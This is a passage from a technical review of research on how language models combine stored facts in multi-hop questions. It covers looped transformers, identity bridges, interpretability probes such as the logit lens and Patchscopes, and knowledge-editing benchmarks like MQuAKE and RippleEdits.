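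To study the upper layers, the researchers tested whether a linear map (multiplication by a fixed matrix) could predict the final layer's activation from layer 5's. The fit was nearly perfect for one-hop queries and much worse for two-hop queries. This supports the idea that the upper layers do little more than convert a finished answer in the one-hop case, but it doesn't show that they can't look up the fact.

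Blocking attention gave more direct evidence about what the upper layers use. Preventing layers 6 to 8 from reading the position of the entity lowered accuracy on one-hop queries only slightly, but preventing them from reading the position that holds the bridge entity lowered accuracy on two-hop queries to nearly zero.

The best evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers gave only the upper layers extra training on the isolated facts, using layer-5 activations for the entity and relation as input instead of tokens. Accuracy on Test-IO and Test-OO rose substantially, even though this training included no two-hop examples. The model had lacked these facts in a form that its upper layers could use.

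A model can also represent the bridge entity long before using it. Ye and colleagues examined layer-5 activations with the logit lens, a method that converts an activation into the token it would predict. While the model was still memorising, the method recovered the bridge entity for 92.1% of practised facts, but the model could answer very few new two-hop questions. Recovering the bridge entity from a model's activations is therefore weak evidence that the model is composing facts.

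Ye and colleagues found stronger evidence by moving activations between unrelated questions. For example, they might insert the activation for Ben from "Ada, father, spouse" into "Eve, teacher, employer". A model that works in two steps should then name Ben's employer, which is the answer to neither question. In the trained model, this often worked for activations from the middle layers at the position of the first relation, but it almost never worked during the memorising stage.

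Activations for the same bridge entity also became more similar across questions as accuracy rose. But in larger models and on three-hop questions, this similarity levelled off well before accuracy did. So besides representing Ben consistently, the model has to learn to use that representation to answer the question.

### Using the same layers twice

If the upper layers lack facts that the lower layers have, one remedy is a looped transformer, which runs the same block of layers more than once. Part of GPT-6 Astra reportedly does this. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, layers 5 to 8 share their weights with layers 1 to 4, so every fact that the first pass can look up is also available to the second.

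For this to work, the block has to accept its own output as input, so Ben as an intermediate result must resemble Ben as an input token. The researchers measured the cosine similarity between the bridge entity at layer 5 of a two-hop query and the same entity at layer 1 of a one-hop query. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. It was −0.003 in the standard model and 0.813 in the looped one.

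The looped models did far better on chains with an isolated second fact. The researchers tested two designs, one like GPT-2 and one like Llama, on artificial tokens and on sentences based on Wikidata:

| Design and data | Test-II | Test-OI | Test-IO | Test-OO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, artificial | 100% | 97% | 97% | 84% |
| Llama, artificial | 100% | 99% | 83% | 54% |
| GPT, Wikidata | 100% | 98% | 79% | 66% |
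| Llama, Wikidata | 99% | 98% | 74% | 62% |

An appendix gives lower scores for the looped model, 80% on Test-OI and 60% on Test-OO. The difference may come from the number of layers, since deeper looped models did better and a four-layer one reached only about 10% on Test-OO. Even 60% on Test-OO is a large improvement over the standard model, which scored near zero.

The researchers also tried to reproduce the effect without sharing weights by training the lower and upper halves separately on every fact. Accuracy was high on Test-IO but only 25% on Test-OI and 15% on Test-OO, so giving the upper layers a second copy of the facts wasn't enough to match looping. Sharing weights probably also helps by making the two halves represent entities in the same way.

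*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) supports the role of shared weights. Its models run a four-layer block one, two, four or eight times and were trained on a graph of the same size. Repeating the block was enough for them to combine isolated facts. In *DiscoLoop* (2026), a plain looped transformer carried out the second hop in its second pass, but it was far from perfect, particularly on combinations unlike those in training.

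### The identity bridge

The similarity between Ben as an output and Ben as an input can also come from the training data. In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) added what they call an identity bridge, examples in which the model repeats a bridge entity, as in "Ben → Ben". The rest of the training data consisted of one-hop facts, so every two-hop question was of the Test-OO type.

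GPT-2-style models couldn't answer the two-hop questions without the identity examples. With them, the models were almost always right when the data had only one first relation. Accuracy declined as the number of first relations rose to nine, which gave each subject up to nine possible answers. Models built like Llama, Qwen and Gemma showed the same decline.

To find out how the identity examples help, Lin and colleagues analysed a one-layer model that adds up a score from each input token. For the query "A, r1, r2", the score of answer C is:

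score(C) = W(A, C) + W(r1, C) + W(r2, C)

Here W(A, C) is how much token A raises the score of output C. The two relations mainly determine whether the output is a bridge entity or a final answer, so A itself has to raise the score of the right C, even though no training example contains both A and C.

The identity examples create this preference indirectly. When the input is B, they train the model to favour B as the output, and the second-hop facts train it to favour C. When the input is A, the first-hop facts train it to favour B. Training tends to find simple solutions in which related tokens share a pattern, so the model also comes to favour C when the input is A. For a single first relation and many entities, Lin and colleagues prove, under some technical assumptions, that the right answer gets the highest score with identity examples but not without them.

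This model goes straight from A to C, which Lin and colleagues call a shortcut. It learns the link even though A and C never appear together in training, so a document search like the one behind SOCRATES wouldn't detect it. But each relation adds the same amounts to the scores whatever the subject is, so the model has trouble choosing when A has several possible answers.

Stronger weight decay or smaller initial weights improved accuracy on data with more relations. In these models, the activations for "A, r1" also moved closer to those for B, which looks more like finding the bridge entity first than linking the input directly to the answer.

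Lin and colleagues argue that large language models acquire something like an identity bridge in pretraining, because they learn to repeat text. They fine-tuned several models on single facts, then tested them with prompts that left out the first relation, such as "the novel was born in the city of". When a model had learned to answer the full two-hop question, the correct city usually became more likely after the shortened prompt too. They take this as evidence that the model links the novel directly to the city. But the model could also have guessed that the prompt refers to the novel's author, who is the bridge entity, and so may still have used that entity to reach the city.

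The experiment with Russ and Hay is a problem for the idea that an identity bridge is enough. Llama 3 can surely repeat the word "Hay", but it couldn't combine the two facts about her. Copying a word from the prompt may not require the model to use the same representation for the word as an input and as an intermediate result.

*Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves that identity examples are necessary for two-hop reasoning in a simplified setting. Wang and colleagues trained transformers that learned to combine practised facts without identity examples, but their training data included two-hop questions. Both identity examples and training on two-hop questions can therefore align the two roles of a bridge entity.

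### More hops need more data

Longer chains are much harder to learn. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained the smallest GPT-2 model from scratch on questions with two to four hops, such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" The training data included every one-hop fact and some of the multi-hop questions. The table shows the smallest number of training questions they tried that gave more than 80% accuracy on new questions with the same number of hops:

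| Dataset | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 entities, 10 relations | 4,000 | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| 500 entities, 20 relations | 20,000 | 200,000 | 2,000,000 |

The model went abruptly from failure to success. On the larger dataset, it answered 6.3% of four-hop questions correctly after training on one million of them, and 100% after training on two million.

Yao and colleagues conclude that the data requirement grows exponentially with the number of hops because the number of possible relation sequences does. With 20 relations, there are 400 two-hop sequences, 8,000 three-hop sequences and 160,000 four-hop sequences. They tested only three chain lengths, which is too few to establish the shape of the curve, and they didn't look for the minimum amount of data needed at two hops. But another experiment supports their explanation. When they allowed only one relation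 in each of the first two positions, the model learned four-hop questions from 20,000 examples, so the length of the chain was not the main problem.

However, the model needed to train on a smaller share of the possible questions as the number of hops grew. On the larger dataset, half of all two-hop questions, a quarter of three-hop questions and an eighth of four-hop questions were enough.

The order of the training questions also greatly affects how much data the model needs. When Yao and colleagues started with two-hop questions and added longer ones in stages, the model learned three-hop questions from 40,000 examples instead of 200,000, and four-hop questions from 100,000 instead of two million. These figures don't count the shorter questions in the training data. Mixing all lengths from the start helped much less. The model apparently learns the first lookup in its early layers and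 then builds later steps on top of it.

Experiments on the trained four-hop model support this picture of one lookup after another. Changing the first bridge entity had the most effect in layer 1, changing the second mattered mainly in layers 2 and 3, and later entities mattered in deeper layers. Yao and colleagues conclude that the number of layers has to grow linearly with the number of hops. They also prove a lower bound for the worst case:

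L ≥ k ÷ (8 × p × d × H)

L is the number of layers, k the number of hops, p the number of bits of precision, d the model's width and H the number of attention heads per layer. The proof assumes that the model's attention pattern doesn't depend on the entity in the question.

The bound is very loose at realistic sizes. For a model with 16-bit precision, a width of 768 and 12 heads, the denominator is about 1.18 million, so the formula requires a second layer only for chains of more than 1.18 million hops. The bound proves that depth must eventually grow with chain length if precision, width and the number of heads stay fixed. It doesn't explain why a four-hop question uses several layers, and the measurements are better evidence for that.

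### Ordering items by rank

Comparing two entities does not require a second hop. Wang and colleagues also trained a transformer on the attributes of 1,000 entities, such as their ages, and on comparisons between them. After long training, the model could compare entities whose values it had seen only as isolated facts. Its lower layers look up both values in parallel and its upper layers compare them, so it needs to store each fact only once.

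In that task the training data includes the values. In transitive inference, a model trains only on comparisons between neighbouring items and must judge pairs that are further apart. It can still succeed by learning one number, or rank, for each item.

Suppose the true order is A > B > C > D > E, and the training data contains only A > B, B > C, C > D and D > E. Win counts can't separate B, C and D, because each of them wins one comparison and loses one. But suppose a simple model starts with every rank at 0 and tries to make the first rank in each pair exceed the second by 1:

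error = 1 − (rank of winner − rank of loser)

In each round, it adds 0.2 times the error to the winner's rank and subtracts the same amount from the loser's, using the ranks from the start of the round.

| Item | After round 1 | After round 2 | After many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.36 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0.04 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | −0.04 | −1 |
| E | −0.20 | −0.36 | −2 |

In round 1, the changes to each of B, C and D cancel out. A rises because it only wins, and E falls because it only loses. In round 2, the model already predicts that A will beat B, so B loses only 0.16 for losing to A but still gains 0.20 for beating C. D falls below C by the same process.

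The model ranks B above D, although it never saw them together and doesn't use C when it compares them. B ends up 2 ahead of D, and A ends up 4 ahead of E. If the comparison is noisy, the more distant pair is easier to rank, which produces the symbolic distance effect seen in animals.

Geerts and colleagues found this pattern in a two-layer transformer that learned an order of seven images of handwritten characters. When the order stayed the same throughout training, the model stored it in its weights. Although it trained only on neighbouring pairs, it did better than chance on more distant pairs, and its accuracy rose with distance. Its activations also arranged the pairs by how far apart the two items were in the order, as one would expect if it had learned a rank for each item.

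The same kind of transformer behaved differently when the order changed with every prompt and it had to read the comparisons there. It learned to answer perfectly on neighbouring pairs but failed on most distant ones. Geerts and colleagues traced this to attention heads that find the matching pair in the prompt and copy its label, which fails for a pair like B and D because the prompt has no label for it. The model did better on pairs that included A or G, the two ends of the order, because an item at either end always wins or always loses.

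This failure depends on the training data. When Geerts and colleagues included distant pairs in training, the model learned to make transitive inferences from the prompt, although its accuracy didn't rise with distance. A model first trained to work out a linear rule from numerical examples in the prompt could also make these inferences, without training on distant pairs. Its accuracy rose with distance, and it had no copying heads.

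Wang and colleagues gave their transformer a harder ordering problem that combines stored values with comparisons. For some entities, they provided no values, only comparisons with entities whose values were known. The model had to compare two entities whose values were both missing. For example, if X is younger than P, P is younger than Q, and Q is younger than Y, then X is younger than Y.

The transformer got 99.3% of these questions right, compared with 33.3% for guessing. It had inferred the missing values of most of the entities, so it could compare two numbers without searching for P and Q each time. GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both 2024 models, scored at most 37.3%. They received the facts in the prompt and had to search through thousands of them, while the small transformer had already learned them in training.

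Geerts and colleagues also tested large language models on comparisons that either agreed or conflicted with general knowledge. The models made more transitive inferences when the comparisons agreed with what they had learned in training. Asking them to picture the items along a line worked better than asking for a circle, especially when the comparisons conflicted with general knowledge and the models had to rely on the prompt.

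## How a pretrained model passes from B to C

Researchers replaced activations one at a time in small transformers trained on artificial tokens and found where these models identify the bridge entity. Models trained on ordinary text are harder to study because they can also reach C by a shortcut. Researchers therefore look for a representation of the bridge entity inside the model, then alter it to see whether the answer changes.

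### Reading and replacing a hidden state

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, called a hidden state, which it revises at each layer. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each token separately and seems to supply much of the factual knowledge. The final hidden state of the last token determines the next word.

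Decoding means translating an intermediate hidden state into words. The logit lens treats the state as if it came from the final layer. This works well in late layers but often fails in early ones, which may represent the same information differently. Patchscopes uses a second prompt that lists a few names with short descriptions and ends with a placeholder, whose hidden state it replaces with the one being decoded. If the model then describes John Lennon, the hidden state probably represented him.

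As experiments with small transformers showed, a model doesn't necessarily use a bridge entity that researchers can decode from its hidden states. Patching tests whether it does by replacing a hidden state, or part of one, with another and letting the model finish its computation. If replacing the representation of Texas with that of California changes the answer from Austin to Sacramento, the answer depends on the patched representation.

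### Two hops in TwoHopFact

The prompt about the mother of the singer of "Superstition" comes from TwoHopFact, a dataset that Yang and colleagues built. Its prompts fall into 52 types, and each prompt has a one-hop counterpart, such as "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The researchers used the dataset to look for each hop separately in Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

For the first hop, they applied the logit lens at the end of the description "the singer of 'Superstition'":

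recall = log p(first token of "Stevie Wonder" | hidden state)

They then changed the description so that it no longer referred to Stevie Wonder. One version named another song, "Thriller", and the other changed the relation, as in "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". If the model works out who the singer is, recall should be higher with the original description than with a changed one. By chance, it would be higher half the time.

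For the second hop, they compared the model's predictions after the two-hop prompt, p₂, with its predictions after the one-hop prompt, p₁:

consistency = −½ H(p₂, p₁) − ½ H(p₁, p₂)

H is the cross-entropy, which measures how badly one set of predictions matches the other, so higher consistency means closer agreement. The researchers nudged the hidden state in the direction that most increased recall of Stevie Wonder, and checked whether consistency rose as well. Chance is again 50%. The table shows how often each test succeeded at the best layer:

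| Test | 7 billion | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, with the starting entity changed | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| First hop, with the relation changed | 63% | 64% | 76% |
| Second hop | 64% | 65% | 61% |

Changing the relation is the better test of the first hop. A model may associate "Superstition" with Stevie Wonder whatever the prompt asks about the song, and this association would raise recall when the song changes but not when only the relation does. The smaller models did worse on the relation test, which suggests that association accounts for some of their success on the other test.

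Larger models were better at the first hop but not at the second. When the starting entity was changed, the number of prompt types that passed the first-hop test more than 80% of the time rose from 18 in the smallest model to 34 in the largest. For the second hop, the number fell from 10 to 5.

In the smallest model, both tests succeeded on the same prompt 46% of the time when the starting entity was changed and 38% of the time when the relation was changed. Yang and colleagues compare these figures with 25%, the rate for two coin flips. But the tests' separate success rates peaked at 71% and 64% in the first case and 63% and 64% in the second, so both would succeed about 45% and 40% of the time even if they were unrelated. The joint results therefore add little evidence that finding the bridge entity leads the model to use it, although the comparison is rough because the peak rates may come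 from different layers.

Success rates differ widely between types of prompt. For prompts about the national anthem of the country that a given president leads, both tests succeeded 66% to 82% of the time, depending on the model and on what the researchers changed. At most 12 of the 52 types exceeded 64%, the threshold Yang and colleagues used for strong evidence of both hops.

The second-hop test also counts only the direction of a change, so a nudge that makes the two sets of predictions very slightly more alike counts as much as one that changes the answer. Neither test requires the model to answer correctly, so they can't explain why a model that knows both facts sometimes fails to combine them.

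### When the second hop starts too late

*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) compared two-hop prompts that a model answered correctly with ones it got wrong. The prompts came from Wikidata, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", and those that a model could still answer without the song or without the first relation were removed. For the successes, the model also had to name the performer correctly, and for the failures, it had to answer both one-hop prompts correctly.

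The researchers used Patchscopes to look for the bridge entity, John Lennon, at the end of the description ("Imagine") and for the answer, Yoko Ono, at the last token of the prompt ("is"). The first two result columns below cover only successes and show how often each name was readable and the average layer at which it first appeared. The last column covers failures and shows the results of an experiment called back-patching.

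| Model | Layers | Bridge entity readable | Answer readable | Failures rescued, by position of patch (description / last token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 56% (layer 8.9) | 73% (layer 16.2) | 41% / 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 49% (7.7) | 71% (16.9) | 32% / 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 46% (8.9) | 74% (13.5) | 39% / 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 63% (27.1) | 86% (30.7) | 57% / 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 75% (5.4) | 80% (14.1) | 66% / 56% |
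| Pythia 12B | 36 | 73% (5.0) | 77% (13.5) | 63% / 62% |

In all six models, the bridge entity appeared in earlier layers than the answer. Information also had to travel from the description to the last token. Biran and colleagues looked for this transfer in three ways. In one, they blocked the last token's attention to the end of the description for seven layers at a time and checked whether the answer changed. At least one of the three methods detected the transfer in 78% to 97% of the questions answered correctly, mostly in the middle layers.

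They conclude that the early layers find Lennon and the later layers find his wife. This would explain why a model can store both facts and still fail. If it finds Lennon too late, the remaining layers may lack the fact about his marriage, just as the upper layers of the small transformers lacked isolated facts.

Back-patching tests this explanation. The researchers recorded a hidden state from a later layer, ran the same prompt again, and inserted the state at the same token in an earlier layer. The model could then process the later result with layers it had already passed, much as a looped transformer does. At least one patch produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the token.

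These shares are upper estimates of what back-patching can do, because Biran and colleagues tried every pair of layers and counted a failure as rescued if any pair worked. A 32-layer model has 496 possible pairs, so some right answers may be lucky, especially when the answer is a common one. A useful control would be to count how often some pair produces a particular wrong answer of the same kind. The reported 100% success rate on prompts the model already answered correctly uses the same lenient criterion, so it doesn't show that back-patching is harmless. Biran and colleagues acknowledge that back-patching isn't practical unless one can choose the layers in advance.

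The timing of the bridge entity provides only mixed support. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity appeared at layer 11.9 on average in failures, three layers later than in successes. But the delay was only 0.2 layers in Llama 2 7B, and in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier in failures.

Biran and colleagues also looked for the bridge entity at the last token. In three of the four Llama models, it first became readable there later, on average, than the answer did, which is hard to reconcile with a simple sequence from bridge entity to answer. However, the averages cover different sets of prompts, and the model could use the bridge entity from the description without making it readable at the last token.

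### From Dallas to Austin, with and without Texas

Patching tests more directly whether a model uses the bridge entity. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They replaced the model's MLPs with a more interpretable approximation built from 30 million features, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept. They then traced which features influenced which others as the model produced the answer.

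In the resulting graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while the word "capital" activates features that favour naming a capital. Together, these lead the model to answer "Austin". Because the graph describes an approximation of the model, the researchers checked it by suppressing groups of features in the original. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left those for naming a capital largely intact, and the model gave other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

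For the main test, they ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and identified the features for California. Then they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento".

Lindsey and colleagues also found several paths to the answer in the graph, and conclude that the two-step route "coexists alongside" a shortcut that reaches Austin without Texas. The prompt still contained "Dallas" during the swap, so any direct link to Austin should have kept working. The answer changed anyway, so the altered state outweighed the shortcut. This doesn't show how much each route contributes without intervention. The example was also selected from the method's successes, and the researchers estimate that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

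The balance between the two routes seems to depend on the relations involved. Khandelwal and Pavlick applied the logit lens to Llama 3 3B on 12 tasks, using examples the model answered correctly. When the model had to translate the opposite of an English word into Spanish, the English opposite was visible before the Spanish answer in nearly every case. When it had to give the birth year of a film's director, the director was almost never visible. Across all tasks, 82% of examples showed either a strong trace of the intermediate step or almost none.

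The arrangement of words inside the model partly predicts which route it takes. Khandelwal and Pavlick tested whether adding one fixed list of numbers, v, to the representation of any input in a task gives roughly the representation of its answer:

representation of answer ≈ representation of input + v

The better this worked for a task, the weaker the traces of an intermediate step, a relationship that accounted for 65% of the variation between tasks. Accuracy was much less closely related to these traces (22%), so a model can do well with or without the intermediate step.

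A missing trace doesn't prove that a model skipped the bridge entity, since the logit lens often misses information in early layers. However, a version of Patchscopes gave similar results. The prompts never named the relations, which may also have made direct answers more likely. Changing a fact about B affects the answer only if the model uses that fact, so a direct route limits what editing can achieve.

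### Answers that appear before the bridge entity

If a model does one hop after another, the bridge entity should become readable before the answer does. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-J 6B and Llama 3 8B on MQuAKE, a set of two- to four-hop questions. The study applied Patchscopes to questions where the model correctly answered both the full question and each hop on its own.

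The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B. The layer numbers are averages, and the last column includes only questions for which both names were readable.

| Hops | First bridge entity readable at the starting entity | Answer readable at the last token | Questions where the answer came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Layer 4.6 | Layer 10.1 | 37% of 258 |
| Three | Layer 4.1 | Layer 4.6 | 46% of 185 |
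| Four | Layer 5.6 | Layer 4.2 | 70% of 116 |

In Llama, the answer to four-hop questions appeared, on average, before even the first bridge entity. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. Their statement that two-hop questions show no inversion is true of the averages, but they counted it in 37% of individual questions. The four-hop average was inverted only in Llama. In GPT-J, the answer appeared at layer 9.5, well after the first bridge entity at layer 5.4.

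They explain these results with what they call probabilistic recall and extraction. In this account, the early layers bring up many possibly relevant facts at once, at the last token as well as at the starting entity. The model can therefore have the answer available before it has worked out every step. Later attention layers then pick out the information that fits the question. The probability of an answer C is a sum over all the routes that lead to it:

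p(C) = p(step-by-step route) × p(C | step-by-step route) + p(direct route) × p(C | direct route) + other routes

On this view, researchers see a neat sequence in two-hop questions because the step-by-step route is the most likely one for those questions, and other routes are easier to see in longer questions. Liu and colleagues also suggest that back-patching helps by strengthening early recall of the answer, whereas Biran and colleagues think it gives the second hop access to layers that hold the right fact.

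The early appearance of the answer may be partly an artefact of the method. When Patchscopes reads an early layer, the model often produces near-random text, and Liu and colleagues warn that this text can include common names, such as countries, that happen to match the answer. They therefore repeated the analysis after discarding the 90% of outputs least related to the question. The four-hop inversion in Llama 3 remained, but the gap shrank from 1.4 layers to 0.2 with one filter and 0.8 with another.

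Another possibility is a relation-object shortcut. For example, any question that asks for a continent may bring up "Europe". Biran and colleagues removed questions that a model can answer without the starting entity, but Liu and colleagues don't report doing so. Their filters keep outputs that are related to the question, so they wouldn't remove a guess like "Europe".

The researchers also tested whether the early signal matters. They added noise to the starting entity, recorded the resulting activations, and inserted these one at a time into an undisturbed run:

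effect = p(right answer, undisturbed) − p(right answer, with the inserted activation)

In GPT-J, disturbing the early layers had more effect at the last few tokens than at the starting entity. In Llama 3 8B, the stronger model, it had much less effect at the last few tokens than at the starting entity. Llama 3 8B shows the clearest inversion but seems to depend little on the early signal at the end of the question, which weakens the case that this signal produces its answers.

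### Swapping the unspoken step in larger models

Experiments on larger models give more support to the step-by-step route. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, introduced a decoding method called the Jacobian lens. The logit lens multiplies a hidden state h by the matrix U that normally turns the final hidden state into word scores. The Jacobian lens adds a correction, J, for the layers in between (both formulas leave out a normalisation step):

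logit lens scores = U × h

Jacobian lens scores = U × J × h

The researchers computed J for a layer by measuring how a small change to its hidden states affects the final hidden states, at the same token and at later tokens, and averaging over 1,000 texts. The method finds the words that a hidden state tends to make the model output, now or later. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, analyse this reading of the hidden state as an average over expected future outputs. A word in the reading could therefore be one the model is about to output, and only an intervention can show that it is a step in the reasoning.

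Anthropic researchers tested prompts such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". "Spider" appeared in the model's middle layers, and when the researchers replaced the "spider" component of the hidden state with the "ant" component, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-hop prompts, swapping the bridge entity in this way changed the model's top answer to the one for the new entity in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

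A swap could also succeed if the component for "ant" already contained some of the answer "6". To check this, the researchers compared swapping the bridge entity with swapping the answers directly. In successful trials on Sonnet 4.5, the bridge-entity swap took effect earlier in the model, by a median of about 17% of its depth. This is good evidence that the model used the bridge entity to find the answer, at least when the swap worked. In the other trials, the model may have found the answer without the bridge entity, or the swap may have captured only part of the concept.

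In a further test with 90 two-hop prompts, the researchers found a representation of each bridge entity without using the lens. The component that the lens identifies typically explained only 10% to 15% of that representation's variance, but swapping it alone redirected the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the rest of the representation redirected the answer in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the researchers held the lens component fixed.

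They also removed the ten most active lens components at every token, except those for words the model was about to output. Doing this across a wide band of layers cut two-hop accuracy from nearly perfect to nearly zero. It barely affected multiple-choice knowledge questions and simple classification, but it also worsened performance on translation and open-ended trivia questions, so it disrupts more than the composition of facts.

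The lens's limits matter for the dispute over layer order. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that it works mainly with single tokens and only in a certain range of layers. In Anthropic's models, its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the network. Liu and colleagues found the early answers in Llama 3 at around layer 4 of 32, which is within the first third, so the lens might miss similar signals in Claude.

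One longer calculation gives some evidence for both accounts. For "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7", Opus 4.5 has to find 21, then 42, then 49. All three numbers rose together in the lens readings in the early middle layers, as one might expect if the model recalled many candidates at once. In later layers, they reached the top of the readings in the order of the calculation. Patching confirmed that each number mattered at about the depth where the lens showed it. This is a single example from arithmetic, and chains of remembered facts may work differently.

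*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) measures which layers matter most when Llama and Qwen 3 models answer MQuAKE questions, and finds that the models don't rely more on deeper layers for questions with more hops. By contrast, Yao and colleagues found that later bridge entities mattered in deeper layers of a small model trained on artificial chains. The Llama and Qwen result counts against the idea that models process hops in strict order through the layers, but it could also arise if the models often fail the longer questions, since a model that doesn't combine the facts wouldn't need the extra depth.

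### Experiments that could settle the order of the hops

The two accounts are hard to separate because probabilistic recall also allows for a step-by-step route. If that route can have whatever weight the data require, probabilistic recall fits almost any result. It is more useful to ask how much weight the route has and whether that weight falls as chains get longer.

Swapping the first bridge entity in questions with two, three and four hops would help to answer this. If models work through the hops in order, the swap should change the answer to match the new entity at every length, as long as the model knows the facts about that entity. If early recall replaces this process in longer chains, models should give the original answer more often as hops are added. A separate check would have to show that the swap itself works equally well at each length. The success rates reported for Claude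 cover only two-hop prompts.

Researchers could also track the early answer during the swap. Suppose Patchscopes decodes "Austin" from the last token at layer 4, and they then replace Texas with California from the first layer onward. If the early answer changes to "Sacramento", the model was probably using Texas before Patchscopes could detect it, and the apparent inversion comes from the limits of decoding. If the early answer remains "Austin" while the final answer changes, the model recalled Austin separately but didn't rely on it.

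Researchers could use a simpler control to test for guessing, keeping the wording of a question but changing the starting entity so that the right answer is different. If "Europe" is just as readable in the early layers when the right answer is "Asia", its early appearance is not evidence that the model has recalled a later hop.

Back-patching could also distinguish between the accounts if the inserted state came from another question. Suppose the model is asked for the spouse of Ada's father, who is Ben. A researcher could take the hidden state for "Eve's brother", who is also Ben, after checking that it doesn't already contain the name of Ben's wife, Clara. If the second hop starts too late, inserting this state in an early layer should be enough to produce "Clara". If back-patching works by strengthening an answer that the model has already recalled, this state should help much less than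 one that contains "Clara". The researcher would need to choose the layers on one set of questions and test them on another, because trying hundreds of layer pairs could produce a correct answer by chance.

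## Changing one fact and testing what follows

Suppose a model has learned that Ada is a French citizen, and a researcher edits this fact so that the model gives her country as Japan. If the model composes facts, it should also change its answer to "Who is the head of state of Ada's country?" If it relies on a memorised link between Ada and the French president, it will keep giving the old answer. Before the edit, both methods produce the same name, so the answer doesn't show which one the model uses.

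In general, an edit replaces (A, r1, B) with (A, r1, B*), where B* is a new entity. If the model has also learned (B*, r2, C*), composing the two facts gives C*, while a direct link from A to C still gives C. Most test edits are deliberately false, so the training text is unlikely to connect A with C*.

The old answer is harder to interpret than the new one. *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports edits to facts in GPT-J and Llama 2 7B, with three multi-hop questions about each change. In 15% to 24% of cases, depending on the model and the editing method, the model gave the old answer at least once even though it answered every single-hop question correctly. This happened more often when A and C frequently appear together in Wikipedia, which suggests a direct link between them. But a model would also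 give the old answer if it still retrieved the old bridge entity, France, and then correctly named its head of state. Disabling the neurons most important for the old answers changed success rates by less than three percentage points, so direct links are probably not the main obstacle.

### Building tests from Wikidata chains

Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQuAKE*, turned Wikidata chains into editing tests in four steps:

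1. Sample chains of two to four triples, using 37 common relations and well-known entities.
2. Keep a chain only if GPT-J, their main test model, recalls every fact in it.
3. Have ChatGPT write three questions about each chain without naming the bridge entities.
4. Replace the object of one or more facts with a random object of the same relation, follow the chain from there, and keep the case if the final answer changes.

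In one case, the edits make James Watt the creator of WALL-E and move the headquarters of Watt's employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing. The answer to "Where is the headquarters of the employer of WALL-E's creator?" therefore changes from Emeryville, the home of Pixar, to Beijing. The main dataset has 9,218 such cases. Another dataset has 1,868 cases based on real changes between 2021 and 2023, such as the change of British prime minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak.

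One of the leading editing methods at the time was ROME (2022), which changes the weights of a single MLP. It treats the MLP as a table that takes a representation of the subject, k, and returns facts about it. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, give a simple version of the update, which replaces the weight matrix W with:

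W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ ÷ (kᵀk)

Multiplying this by k gives v*, the output that makes the model name the new object. The added term has no effect on an input perpendicular to k.

After these edits, GPT-J recalled 88.3% of the new facts, and it recalled every fact in the new chain in 84.6% of cases. But Zhong and colleagues found that it answered only 7.4% of the multi-hop questions, down from 40.5% before editing, even though it needed to answer only one of three wordings of each question correctly. Its compositionality gap therefore rose from about 60% to at least 91%. With a chain of thought, the edited model answered 37.3% of two-hop questions, close to the 39.5% it answered before editing. So on the shortest chains, it could often use a new fact once it had written it down, but longer chains remained much harder.

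Zhong and colleagues also proposed a method that does not change the model's weights. The model writes one sub-question at a time and checks each answer against a searchable list of edits. This raised GPT-J's overall score to 38.9%, but the model writes out its steps, so the method avoids latent composition.

Some early results with many simultaneous edits are unreliable. *DeepEdit* (2024) reports that in MQuAKE's standard subset of 3,000 cases, edits from other cases made 998 of the stored answers wrong. Zhong and colleagues corrected the subset in September 2024. The scores above come from editing one case at a time, so this problem doesn't affect them.

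Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, introduced RippleEdits, which tests a wider range of consequences. One edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The questions then include:

- **Compositionality I:** What is the profession of Prince's sibling? The new sibling is the bridge entity.
- **Compositionality II:** Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? The founder is Prince, so the new sibling is the answer.
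- **Logical generalisation:** Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? The relation is symmetric, so the answer should be Prince.

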